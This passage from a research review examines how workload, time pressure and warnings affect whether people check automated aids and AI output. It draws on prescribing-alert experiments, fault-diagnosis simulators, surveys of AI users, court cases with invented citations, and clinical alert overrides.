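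Reports of an earlier experiment from the same laboratory conflict, which makes the effect of load on trust even less clear. The title of the 2019 paper by Sato, Yamani and colleagues is *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, but the 2022 paper summarises the same experiment as showing that load reduces trust when people perceive a high risk. Busy people's stated trust is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether they will check. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), who tested 17 military aviators in a multitasking simulation, say it is still unclear how closely stated trust matches actual use.

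It's also unclear whether the students in the 2022 experiment should have looked at the gauges more often. The warning light gave 12 false alarms for every 28 real ones, but it never missed a fault. A student who ignored the gauges until the light turned red would have missed no faults, so looking less could have been a good use of time.

The machines in these experiments also made more errors than most that people use at work. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, calls the error rates of about 30 per cent in previous experiments unrealistically high. Such frequent errors give people regular reasons to doubt a machine. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people became much worse at monitoring a system when it was about as reliable as real ones are. Experiments with unreliable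 machines may therefore understate how much busy people miss when they use reliable ones.

### Prescribing with alerts that are sometimes wrong

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied checks that are hard in themselves in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients on a computer. Each patient came with a list of medicines, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, an alert appeared when the student prescribed the dangerous medicine. For three others, an alert appeared for a safe medicine but not for the dangerous one. For the last three, there were no alerts, and the students knew there would be none.

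The researchers had also told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always double-check them in a drug reference built into the system. The researchers did not say which kinds of alert were unreliable.

Six of the patients came with a short list of three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result. The other three came with eight medicines and nine other facts. For three of the six patients with short lists, the researchers interrupted the student while she was viewing drug information. She had to find three facts, remember them and calculate a dose before she could go on.

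| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine** | | | |
| Short list | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Short list, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Long list | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| **Withheld a safe medicine** | | | |
| Short list | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Short list, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Long list | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

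Students missed about half of the dangerous medicines when they had no alerts and more than three quarters when the alerts were incorrect. Besides these omission errors, students made commission errors, withholding a safe medicine in nearly two thirds of the cases with a false alert. When the alerts were wrong, neither the interruption nor the longer list reliably changed how often students made either kind of error.

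The false alert, rather than the missing one, may have caused some of the omission errors. A student who had just removed one medicine may have felt that she had found the problem and stopped looking. The experiment can't separate these effects, because every patient with a missing alert also had a false one.

Relying on such alerts can still be sensible. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced omission errors by about 41 percentage points and commission errors by 2, while incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 29 points and commission errors by 57. If both kinds of error are equally bad, alerts do more good than harm when they are right for more than two in three patients. In the experiment they were right for only half, so the students' opinion of them was too high.

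### Why the extra load made no difference

After the interruption, the students' partly completed orders were still on the screen, and they had unlimited time to find their place. Lyell and colleagues suggest this is why the interruption did so little, and that a more demanding competing task might have had an effect. Their comparison also leaves out students who never triggered the interruption, including 36 of the 120 in the cases without alerts. In a flight simulation, *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024) similarly found that the number of interruptions affected how fast people responded but not how much they trusted the automation.

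The longer list may not have made the dangerous medicine harder to find. Without alerts, students missed it about as often on long lists as on short ones. A short list has 12 possible clashes between two medicines or between a medicine and one of the other facts, and a long list has 100. Checking every combination would have taken about eight times as long, but the median time only doubled, from 2 minutes 45 seconds to 5 minutes 25 seconds. The students evidently didn't check them all, and perhaps looked out for dangers they already knew.

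Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reported a similar result in 2014 from an experiment with family doctors. The doctors were less accurate on harder cases when they had no advice from a computer, but harder cases did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Too much load or too little effort

In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used the students' reports of their own cognitive load to test whether overload caused the errors. The students found the long lists more demanding, but those who missed a dangerous medicine reported less load than those who caught it. There was no such difference for commission errors.

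If overload were the cause, the students who missed the dangerous medicine should have reported a higher load, not a lower one. The researchers concluded that these students may have put in too little effort. A load rating reflects how hard a person tries as well as how much the task demands, so someone who approves a list after a glance can truthfully report that it was easy. But missing the medicine could also have caused the lower ratings, because students who noticed something wrong had the extra work of figuring out what it was and what to do about it.

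Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured effort more directly by recording which pages of the drug reference each student opened and for how long. They left out the interrupted cases. Students were less likely to open the page about the dangerous medicine when the alerts were incorrect than when there were none. In cases where they opened any page, they spent 34 per cent of their time reading when there were no alerts, 27 per cent when the alerts were incorrect and 18 per cent when they were correct. Students who did not open the page about the dangerous medicine were generally more likely to miss the danger.

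Lengthening the lists from three medicines to eight reduced the share of time students spent reading from 34 to 20 per cent. Multiplying these shares by the median times gives about 55 seconds of reading for short lists and 63 for long ones, or 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same cases. Students with long lists were about as likely as those with short lists to open the page that mattered. They seem to have dealt with the extra work by reading faster or less thoroughly, much as the Duke students sped up before they changed strategy.

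Of the students who opened the right page, 35 per cent still missed the dangerous medicine when they had no alerts, and 46 per cent missed it when the alerts were incorrect. Similarly, 46 per cent withheld a safe medicine after opening a page that contradicted the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It corresponds to the second way of withdrawing attention that Parasuraman and Manzey described.

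These figures correspond to a chance of catching an existing error (d in the rule for a single check) of about 0.65 without alerts and 0.54 with incorrect alerts. Verification was therefore less useful when the alerts were wrong, which is when the students needed it most.

Thirty-four students opened at least one page for every patient, and 11 never opened any. Careful students may both read more and know more about medicines, so the link between reading and catching errors doesn't prove that an extra minute of reading would have helped students who read less.

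### What makes a check hard

In a 2017 review of 40 papers, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, although researchers had long thought it occurs only during multitasking. These single tasks typically required people to diagnose a problem and not just monitor a display. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the risk depends on verification complexity, meaning how much information a person has to take in and relate to confirm that the automation is right. When people do several tasks at once, the complexity of the tasks seems to add up.

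A second task and a hard check may cause trouble in the same way, by taking up working memory. Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold about four items in working memory when they can't rehearse them. If a check requires three items and a second task requires two, a person who could manage either one can't manage both at once. If the check requires only one item, the second task makes little difference. This could explain why adding a task has a large effect in some experiments and none in others.

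Bailey and Scerbo combined both kinds of load. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring other displays for failures. They missed more failures when they saw only numbers and had to remember the limits for four kinds of reading than when they saw dials with the danger zones marked. The dissertation behind the article, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), ranks monitoring difficulty among the most important influences on performance and reports that people got worse at monitoring the number-only displays as they gained experience.

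The prescribing students faced no such demand on memory. Their long lists contained more facts, but these stayed on the screen, and the students did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. Their results therefore fit the idea of verification complexity, though the 2018 analysis counts against a simple version in which more load always means more errors.

In one multitasking experiment, a display that showed more about how the automation worked increased people's workload and made them worse at monitoring the system.

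### Tired people who checked more

Busy people lean on machines more, but tiredness had the opposite effect in an experiment that researchers in Berlin published in 2011. They trained 32 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students could check each diagnosis by calling up readings and graphs, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to. The students also had to record a carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Each student worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake.

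At night, the students took longer over each diagnosis (22.7 seconds, compared with 19.6 by day) and looked at more of the readings needed to check it (97 per cent, compared with 92). Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students working by day followed it, but only one of the 16 working at night did. The seven had looked at an average of 62 per cent of the readings they needed, while the nine day students who rejected the diagnosis had looked at all of them.

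While taking this extra care at night, the students responded to the icon more slowly and rated the work as more effortful. They apparently protected the more important task by taking attention from a minor one. The researchers suggested that people may do this only when their overall workload is fairly low. The students also knew that they were tired and that someone was measuring their performance.

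Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, was short of sleep too, but the Berlin result suggests that this alone need not have made him careless.

### Advice as a kind of evidence

*Automated decision aids* (Loft and colleagues, 2023) used a mathematical model to examine how people incorporate advice into a decision. Participants judged whether aircraft were heading for a conflict, either alone or with an aid that was right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Compared with working alone, they made fewer errors when the aid was right and more when it was wrong. When they gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching cases without advice.

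In an evidence accumulation model, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives the answer whose evidence first reaches a set amount. People with the 95 per cent aid treated its advice directly as evidence. People with the 75 per cent aid mostly used it as an adviser, so it had less direct influence on their answers.

The experiment didn't vary load, but this kind of model shows how load might increase reliance while trust stays the same. Suppose a person chooses an answer once it has 100 units of evidence, and the screen provides 20 units a second for the right answer and 10 for the wrong one. An aid that is wrong adds 6 units a second to the wrong answer. The right answer still reaches 100 first, after 5 seconds. Now suppose another task halves what the person takes in from the screen, to 10 and 5 units a second, while the advice still adds 6 because it takes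 almost no effort to read. The wrong answer now gains 11 units a second and reaches 100 first, after about 9 seconds. The person took longer than before but chose the wrong answer, so a slow answer doesn't necessarily mean a careful check.

How much weight advice deserves depends on how often it is right, which people have to learn. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several models of this learning, using experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. The aid's reliability changed without warning. After each ship, the students saw whether it had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be. Their estimates followed the changes, but with a delay, and depended heavily on the latest result. In the best-known model, the delta rule,

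new estimate = old estimate + rate × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a rate of 0.1, one error lowers an estimate of 90 per cent to 81, and a success on the next ship raises it to about 83.

These students saw every result. A busy user who skips her checks sees very few, so her estimate stays roughly where it was when she last looked, even if the AI has since changed. A single estimate also can't show that the AI does worse on some kinds of case. She would need a separate estimate for each kind, and she would have to notice which kind each result belonged to, which takes more attention when she is already short of it.

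### When load lowers checking

Whether a case waits until someone has time for it may explain much of the difference between the cockpit and prescribing results. Suppose a failure stays visible for 30 seconds, and a person always recognises one when she sees it. She catches every failure if she looks every 10 seconds, and still does if a second task makes her look only every 25 seconds. If a third task stretches the gap to 60 seconds, she catches half. A modest increase in load can therefore have no visible effect until the gap between looks is longer than the time a failure stays visible.

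A dangerous prescription, by contrast, stays on the screen until the student approves or removes it. Other tasks can't take away her chance to check it, though they can make her less willing to check or make her forget. Load should therefore do the most harm when failures pass quickly, or when people have to remember the evidence while doing something else. It should do less harm when the facts stay on the screen, or when people can neglect a minor task, as the sleepy students did. Load can also have little effect because people were hardly checking in the first place. None of these experiments taught people where an AI tends to fail, so they show how load affects checking in general.

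Some jobs produce more cases than people can check, even when the cases can wait. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite figures from the security company Vectra AI that computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about one every 19 seconds, and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. The paper proposes a system for submarines that would estimate an operator's workload from conditions such as the vessel's depth and the number of ships nearby, and hold back less important AI findings when the operator is overloaded. Conklin and colleagues say their main assumption, that these conditions predict how well people review an AI's findings, is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

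People who supervise several AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) may face either situation. If each agent waits for approval, a busy supervisor can return to it later and find the evidence still there. If the agents carry on without her, she is closer to the people in the flight simulator, because an error she would have recognised may be hidden under a dozen later steps by the time she looks.

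## What people warned of errors do when checking takes effort

To find out whether people use what they know about a machine's errors, researchers have to tell them about those errors, make checking take some effort and watch what they do. Only a few researchers have done this, and most of them gave people a general warning that the machine could be wrong, without describing where it tends to fail.

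### Warning people and letting them see a failure

The most detailed of these studies used the simulated life-support system from the Berlin experiment on sleepy students. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) first trained 56 engineering students to recognise nine kinds of fault, and all of them passed a test. Later, 42 got an automated aid that named the cause of each fault, and the other 14 worked without one. The researchers told the 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

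To check a diagnosis, the students clicked on readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The simplest faults took two readings to check, and others took three or four. The hardest took two readings and two adjustments to the system, because another fault looked almost the same. The students also did the same two side tasks as in the sleep experiment.

Students did slightly less of the necessary checking when it took more work. They completed 97.6 per cent of the steps for the simplest faults, 93.1 per cent for the intermediate ones and 91.1 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid would also carry out the repair did the least checking. Most of them opened the readings but left out the adjustments.

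After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially difficult. Overload doesn't explain the errors well either, because students with the aid rated their workload lower than those without it.

Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed. The readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, but the students who followed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right. Those who rejected it slowed down when the readings didn't fit. If catching an error takes this extra time, a deadline could make people miss errors even if they open all the right readings. The experiment didn't test this with a deadline.

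Seeing the aid fail seems to teach people more than a warning does. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some people experience wrong diagnoses during training. According to an account of the study by Manzey and colleagues, 21 per cent of the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to skip checks. In a related experiment from the same year, 75 per cent followed a wrong diagnosis.

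The second experiment in the 2012 paper tested this with 88 new students, all of whom got the warning. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Warned only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
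| Warned, and had already seen an error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students who had only been warned followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen an error. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.03), though 11 mistakes are too few to show how large the benefit is. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early error opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, and those who had only been warned opened 92.0 per cent.

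The students kept checking almost everything, even as correct diagnoses accumulated and their trust in the aid slowly recovered. The early error may have made them expect more errors. A student who has seen one wrong diagnosis in six might put the error rate at about 17 per cent. But once the same student has seen 20 correct diagnoses, the rate is one in 21, or about 5 per cent, and the student should have less reason to check. The students may have formed a habit of checking that no longer depended on how much they trusted the aid.

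The side tasks were the same for everyone, so it's unclear whether students would keep this habit under a heavier load. The early error also taught them that the aid could fail, but not which kinds of diagnosis to doubt.

### Extra checks in the wrong place

A warning can make people check more without making their decisions better. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The first screen showed the AI's rating of every applicant. Further screens showed an overview of each applicant, more detailed pages on their education, abilities and personality, and a transcript of their conversation with a chatbot.

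The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The AI overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and it underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". People could find these errors only by reading the overviews and detailed pages.

One group learned only how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The averages for these two groups are below, with the reliable differences in bold:

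| | Job 1, no warning | Job 1, warned | Job 2, no warning | Job 2, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on overviews | 234 | 121 | 285 | 244 |
| Seconds on detailed pages | 48 | 74 | 44 | 61 |
| Seconds on transcripts | 27 | 36 | 15 | **32** |
| Clicks on overviews | 27.5 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 34.8 |
| Clicks on detailed pages | 12.5 | 22.1 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| Clicks on transcripts | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | **2.9** |
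| Overviews opened | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Detailed pages opened | 8.3 | **15.2** | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Transcripts opened | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | **2.3** |
| Correct choices out of five | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.46 | 4.39 |

Only four of the 18 differences in checking were reliable, and three of those measure much the same thing, the use of transcripts for the second job. The clearest effect of the warning on that job was that people used the transcripts more, but the transcripts didn't contain the evidence needed to find the planted errors.

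The warning doesn't seem to have made people spend more time checking either. On the first job, the average times for the overviews, detailed pages and transcripts add up to 231 seconds for the warned group and 310 for the unwarned group. On the second job, the totals were almost equal, at 337 and 344 seconds. The warned group looked at more pages but spent less time on each.

Their choices were no better, but they rated them more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked how thoroughly they had checked, so the rating partly reflects effort. Even so, a recruiter who feels more confident after a lot of unhelpful checking may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

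The experiment could easily have missed a benefit from the warning, because people who weren't warned already made the right choice more than 80% of the time. Across all the groups, people who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better (correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second), but this may be because careful people do both.

Everyone had the same limit of ten minutes per job, so the study didn't test the effect of time pressure. On average, people seem to have used roughly six to eight minutes, so the limit probably didn't hurry most of them. A third group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it afterwards. They didn't reliably check more than people who got no warning.

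A more specific warning might have helped people make better use of their ten minutes. Someone who knew that the AI missed certain academic titles could have gone straight to the pages on education. The general warning called for checking everything, which takes the longest.

### General warnings and specific ones

Studies of chatbots also suggest that general warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations provide. It distinguishes two reasons why a user might doubt an answer. Something in the answer may look wrong, or the user may know that the AI often makes mistakes with that type of content, such as citations or numbers. Such knowledge can make a user doubt even an answer that looks sound.

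In one trial from the review, medical students working on diagnoses with ChatGPT took its advice about as often whether or not they saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes. Another study lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. In a third study, with 400 people, a disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

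Describing the AI's weak spots worked better. In 2023 Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases in three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. People with these descriptions were better at noticing when the AI was wrong and relied on it more appropriately. This is good evidence that people can use what they know about weak spots. But the researchers didn't vary load or time pressure, so it's unclear how well people would use the descriptions when busy.

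Human-factors researchers had explored the same idea with older machines. In the early 2000s, Masalonis and Parasuraman studied "situation-specific trust" in air traffic control aids. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told people in a flight simulator that the reliability of an automated monitoring routine depended on the context. They reported that these participants caught more of its failures than participants in an earlier experiment who hadn't been told this. The participants had several tasks at once, so the result suggests that knowing a system's weak spot can help someone who is fairly busy. It doesn't show how much more this knowledge would have helped someone with only one task.

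An older flight simulation described by Kupfer and colleagues suggests that explaining the reason for a warning matters too. Participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

It's often hard to tell why a warning fails. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies but classify only six as examining verification, while nearly all measured reliance. Most of the studies therefore can't show at which step a warned person went wrong. No study in the review compared error-prone content with safer content in the same experiment, which would show whether people doubt the error-prone content more.

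One study in the review did record how people worked. Liu and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips, and inserted plausible false statements into its replies. The people who overrelied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and start without reading the task properly. Some also accepted false statements after hesitating over them. These were intent errors if they hesitated because they knew they ought to check, but a pause alone doesn't show why someone hesitated.

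### Knowledge and pressure in the same experiment

None of these experiments varied both what people knew about the machine's errors and how much load or time pressure they were under. Some varied knowledge while pressure stayed the same, and others did the reverse:

| Experiment | What people knew | What a check took | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | The aid could be wrong | Two to four readings, sometimes adjustments too | Difficulty of the check | Slightly less complete checks on harder faults |
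| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | The aid could be wrong; half had seen it happen | The same | Seeing an error | 2 of 44 followed a wrong diagnosis, not 9 of 44 |
| Kupfer and colleagues | One group knew that similar systems had erred | Opening pages on each applicant | Type of instruction | A few more pages opened, choices no better |
| Cabrera and colleagues | Some knew the AI's weak spots | Judging the case oneself | Descriptions of weak spots | Better at noticing the AI's errors |
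| Lyell and colleagues | Alerts were occasionally wrong | Looking up medicines | Interruptions and longer lists | No reliable change in errors when alerts were wrong |
| Rieger and colleagues | The aid could miss threats or raise false alarms | Searching an X-ray | 5 or 10 seconds | No sign of more reliance |

The last two experiments provide some evidence about how warned people act under pressure, and neither found that they relied more on the machine. But a general warning may have helped these people so little that pressure could hardly reduce its benefit.

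If everyone in an experiment knows about an AI's weak spot, the experiment can't show whether a deadline keeps them from using that knowledge or makes people rely more on the AI in general. Suppose they follow 30 per cent of the wrong advice in the weak spot when they have plenty of time and 50 per cent when they are hurried. If people who don't know about the weak spot go from 60 to 80 per cent, then knowing about it prevents 30 points of overreliance with or without the deadline, and the deadline has only made everyone rely more on the AI. If uninformed people instead stay at 60 per cent, the deadline has cut the benefit of knowing about the weak spot from 30 points to 10.

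A useful experiment would need at least four groups: informed and uninformed people, each with and without pressure. It should also include ordinary cases, where the AI's advice is good, to test whether hurried people start rejecting that too. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that pressure stops people from using what they know about an AI's weak spots is an inference from separate findings. Warned people miss errors, people check a little less completely when checking is harder, and cognitive load interferes with some kinds of effortful thinking. These findings make the claim plausible, but they don't show how large the effect is or when it occurs.

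### Who says they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, representative of the US population, about their own use of AI. It comes from Google, which makes generative AI tools, and the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. Seventy per cent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

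The survey also asked people whether, why and how they checked the AI's results. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13 per cent said they always did. About 24 per cent checked rarely or never. Asking people whether they check may prompt them to say they do, so the true rate of checking could be lower.

Some of those who didn't check said their tasks were unimportant, which is a good reason if an error would do them little harm. Others trusted the AI, and one explained that checks seemed less necessary after long use. A third group thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI, and one person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people gave this reason, so we can't tell from the survey how important time is compared with trust.

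About 11 per cent said they checked if a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted something they knew. This takes little effort, but it fails when an error looks normal, as an invented court case usually does. A person can therefore sincerely report checking the AI's output and still miss the errors that are hardest to notice.

Knowledge workers also cited a lack of time in a 2025 survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, another company that sells AI tools. According to Kelley and colleagues' summary, workers said that they checked AI output to ensure its quality but that barriers such as a lack of time limited their critical thinking. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The survey didn't measure whether workers with less time made more mistakes.

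Another survey, reported by Lockey and Gillespie (2025) in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This is compatible with the US survey's finding that three quarters of people check, since someone who checks nine outputs in ten would count towards both figures. Neither figure shows what share of AI output people check, either overall or on the kinds of task where AI is weak.

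*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria that comes closer to connecting people's knowledge of errors with the effort of checking. The researchers, who work for the design company YUX Design, recruited mainly young, educated people through social media and professional networks, so the results don't represent either country as a whole. Among respondents who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5 per cent said they checked AI output, compared with 80.8 per cent of the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037).

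Poor internet connections make checking slower and more expensive, since most people in the survey checked with Google. Respondents who complained of slow answers or a weak signal were somewhat less likely to check (80.7 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent). We would expect this if people check only when it seems worth the effort, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.331). Oyemike and colleagues didn't report whether a poor connection reduced checking among people who had noticed errors, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

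### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated advice, calls the demands of this checking a "verification burden". In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article carried by the Kansas Press Association, she divides the burden into cognitive, time and motivational parts.

Checking takes mental effort because people don't know what to look for. A person writing a report can usually tell when it's finished, but a person checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Knowing where the AI tends to make mistakes should reduce this effort by giving the person a place to start and some idea of when to stop. This knowledge would be especially useful to busy people, provided they remember it.

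Finding an error also adds time, because someone then has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake in an AI's suggestion when fixing it took more work. Someone who finds a mistake but leaves it in place has used what she knows about AI errors, but an experiment that counts only the final answer would record the same result as if she had never checked.

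Checking can be discouraging because a successful check often produces nothing visible. A person who spends an hour checking a draft may end up with the same draft. If her manager counts finished documents, the hour looks wasted, even though nobody could have known beforehand that the draft was sound.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Feigh compares checking AI output to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same is true of AI output, each check becomes less useful as the AI gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to find and people find a smaller share of them.

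People may not notice how much time they spend on AI output. Feigh cites a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 per cent isn't a current estimate. The developers' mistaken impression matters more here, because people who misjudge how long their work takes can't easily tell whether a check is worth the time.

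Organisations can also lose the people who know most about an AI's errors. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang (2026) warn that expert reviewers of AI output may resign and that their junior replacements may trust the AI more and approve its work faster. They argue that employers have to budget for human review. An employer might mistake the faster approvals for an improvement.

### Lawyers who knew

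Court filings with invented citations are the best-documented failures to check AI output at work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he hadn't known it could make up cases. That explanation has become harder to believe as more cases have become public. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,434 cases worldwide by 14 May 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Some of these involve people representing themselves in court rather than lawyers.

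The number of cases shows that publicity and general warnings haven't solved the problem, but it doesn't measure how often warned lawyers skip checks. The database doesn't include filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so nobody knows how many there are. The number of cases also depends on how many people use AI and how carefully judges and opposing lawyers look for false citations.

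Evidence that a lawyer both knew about invented citations and was short of time is harder to find. Renfer, the federal prosecutor, blamed pressure but may not have known about AI errors, while Reeves, the partner in the Alabama case, had been warned but had no known deadline.

Lawyers' own explanations for not checking citations should be treated with caution. A lawyer facing punishment has a reason to mention a deadline, since being rushed sounds better than not caring whether the citations were real. He may also sincerely blame the deadline when he would have skipped the check even with plenty of time. Drafts, messages and records of when he worked could help show whether he was rushed, but showing that this caused him to skip the check would require knowing how often he checked when he had time.

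## Dismissing good advice under load

A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent court cases may delete every case a chatbot suggests, including the real ones, if she has no time to look them up. She is applying what she knows about the AI's errors to all of its suggestions without checking which are wrong. This is heuristic rejection, and it is also underreliance whenever the advice was right.

Most of the evidence on blanket rejection comes from laboratory experiments with alarms and from hospitals, where software interrupts doctors with warnings about prescriptions. Much of this software follows fixed rules and isn't AI in today's sense, but a busy doctor still has to decide which warnings deserve her time.

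### Ignoring everything or accepting everything

Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts, each warning that a medicine may harm a patient. Acting on an alert takes 10 minutes, because she has to find another medicine. Ignoring a correct alert causes 110 minutes of trouble later. Looking up whether an alert is correct takes 3 minutes and always gives the right answer. Under a deadline, each minute she spends now counts as three, while the later trouble counts the same as before. The table shows what each policy costs her in minutes:

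| Correct alerts | Deadline | Act on all | Ignore all | Check each, act on the correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 100 | No | 1,000 | 770 | 370 |
| 7 of 100 | Yes | 3,000 | 770 | 1,110 |
| 40 of 100 | No | 1,000 | 4,400 | 700 |
| 40 of 100 | Yes | 3,000 | 4,400 | 2,100 |
| 90 of 100 | No | 1,000 | 9,900 | 1,200 |
| 90 of 100 | Yes | 3,000 | 9,900 | 3,600 |

With 7 correct alerts and no deadline, ignoring every alert takes 230 minutes less than acting on every alert, but 400 minutes more than checking them. With the deadline, ignoring them all takes the least time. With 40 correct alerts, she should check whether or not she is in a hurry, and with 90 she should act on every alert.

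More generally, let v be the share of alerts that are correct, H the later loss from ignoring a correct one, t the minutes it takes to act on an alert, and w the value of a minute. Ignoring everything beats acting on everything when

v × H < w × t

In the example, this is true on a normal day when fewer than about 9 per cent of alerts are correct, and under the deadline when fewer than about 27 per cent are.

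The costs are invented, but 7 per cent is a realistic figure for some alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) reports that 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3 per cent, were clinically relevant. The researchers chose medicines because doctors often dismissed their alerts, so the figure for all alerts may have been higher.

Knowing which kinds of alert the system gets wrong can make checking worthwhile again. Suppose all 7 correct alerts are among the 50 about clashes between medicines, and the other 50, about duplicate prescriptions, are all wrong. A doctor who knows this checks only the first 50. Under the deadline she loses 660 minutes, compared with 770 if she ignored every alert. A colleague who knows only that 93 per cent of alerts are wrong would do better to ignore them all.

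Minutes are a poor measure of harm to patients. The time saved by ignoring alerts can't justify missing one that would have prevented a death. But a doctor who notices the time alerts take and may never hear about the harm could still drift towards ignoring every alert.

### How often doctors are right to dismiss alerts

Overriding an alert means dismissing it and going ahead with the order. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. The load of alerts can be heavy. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that the software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines doctors ordered for inpatients.

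A high override rate doesn't prove underreliance, because many of the alerts were useless. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors usually checked patients' records to judge whether overrides were appropriate. They approved of 29.4 to 100 per cent of overrides, depending on the study. The range was 63.4 to 100 per cent for allergy alerts and 0 to 95 per cent for alerts about clashes between medicines. Routinely ignoring warnings about clashes could therefore be sensible in one hospital and dangerous in another.

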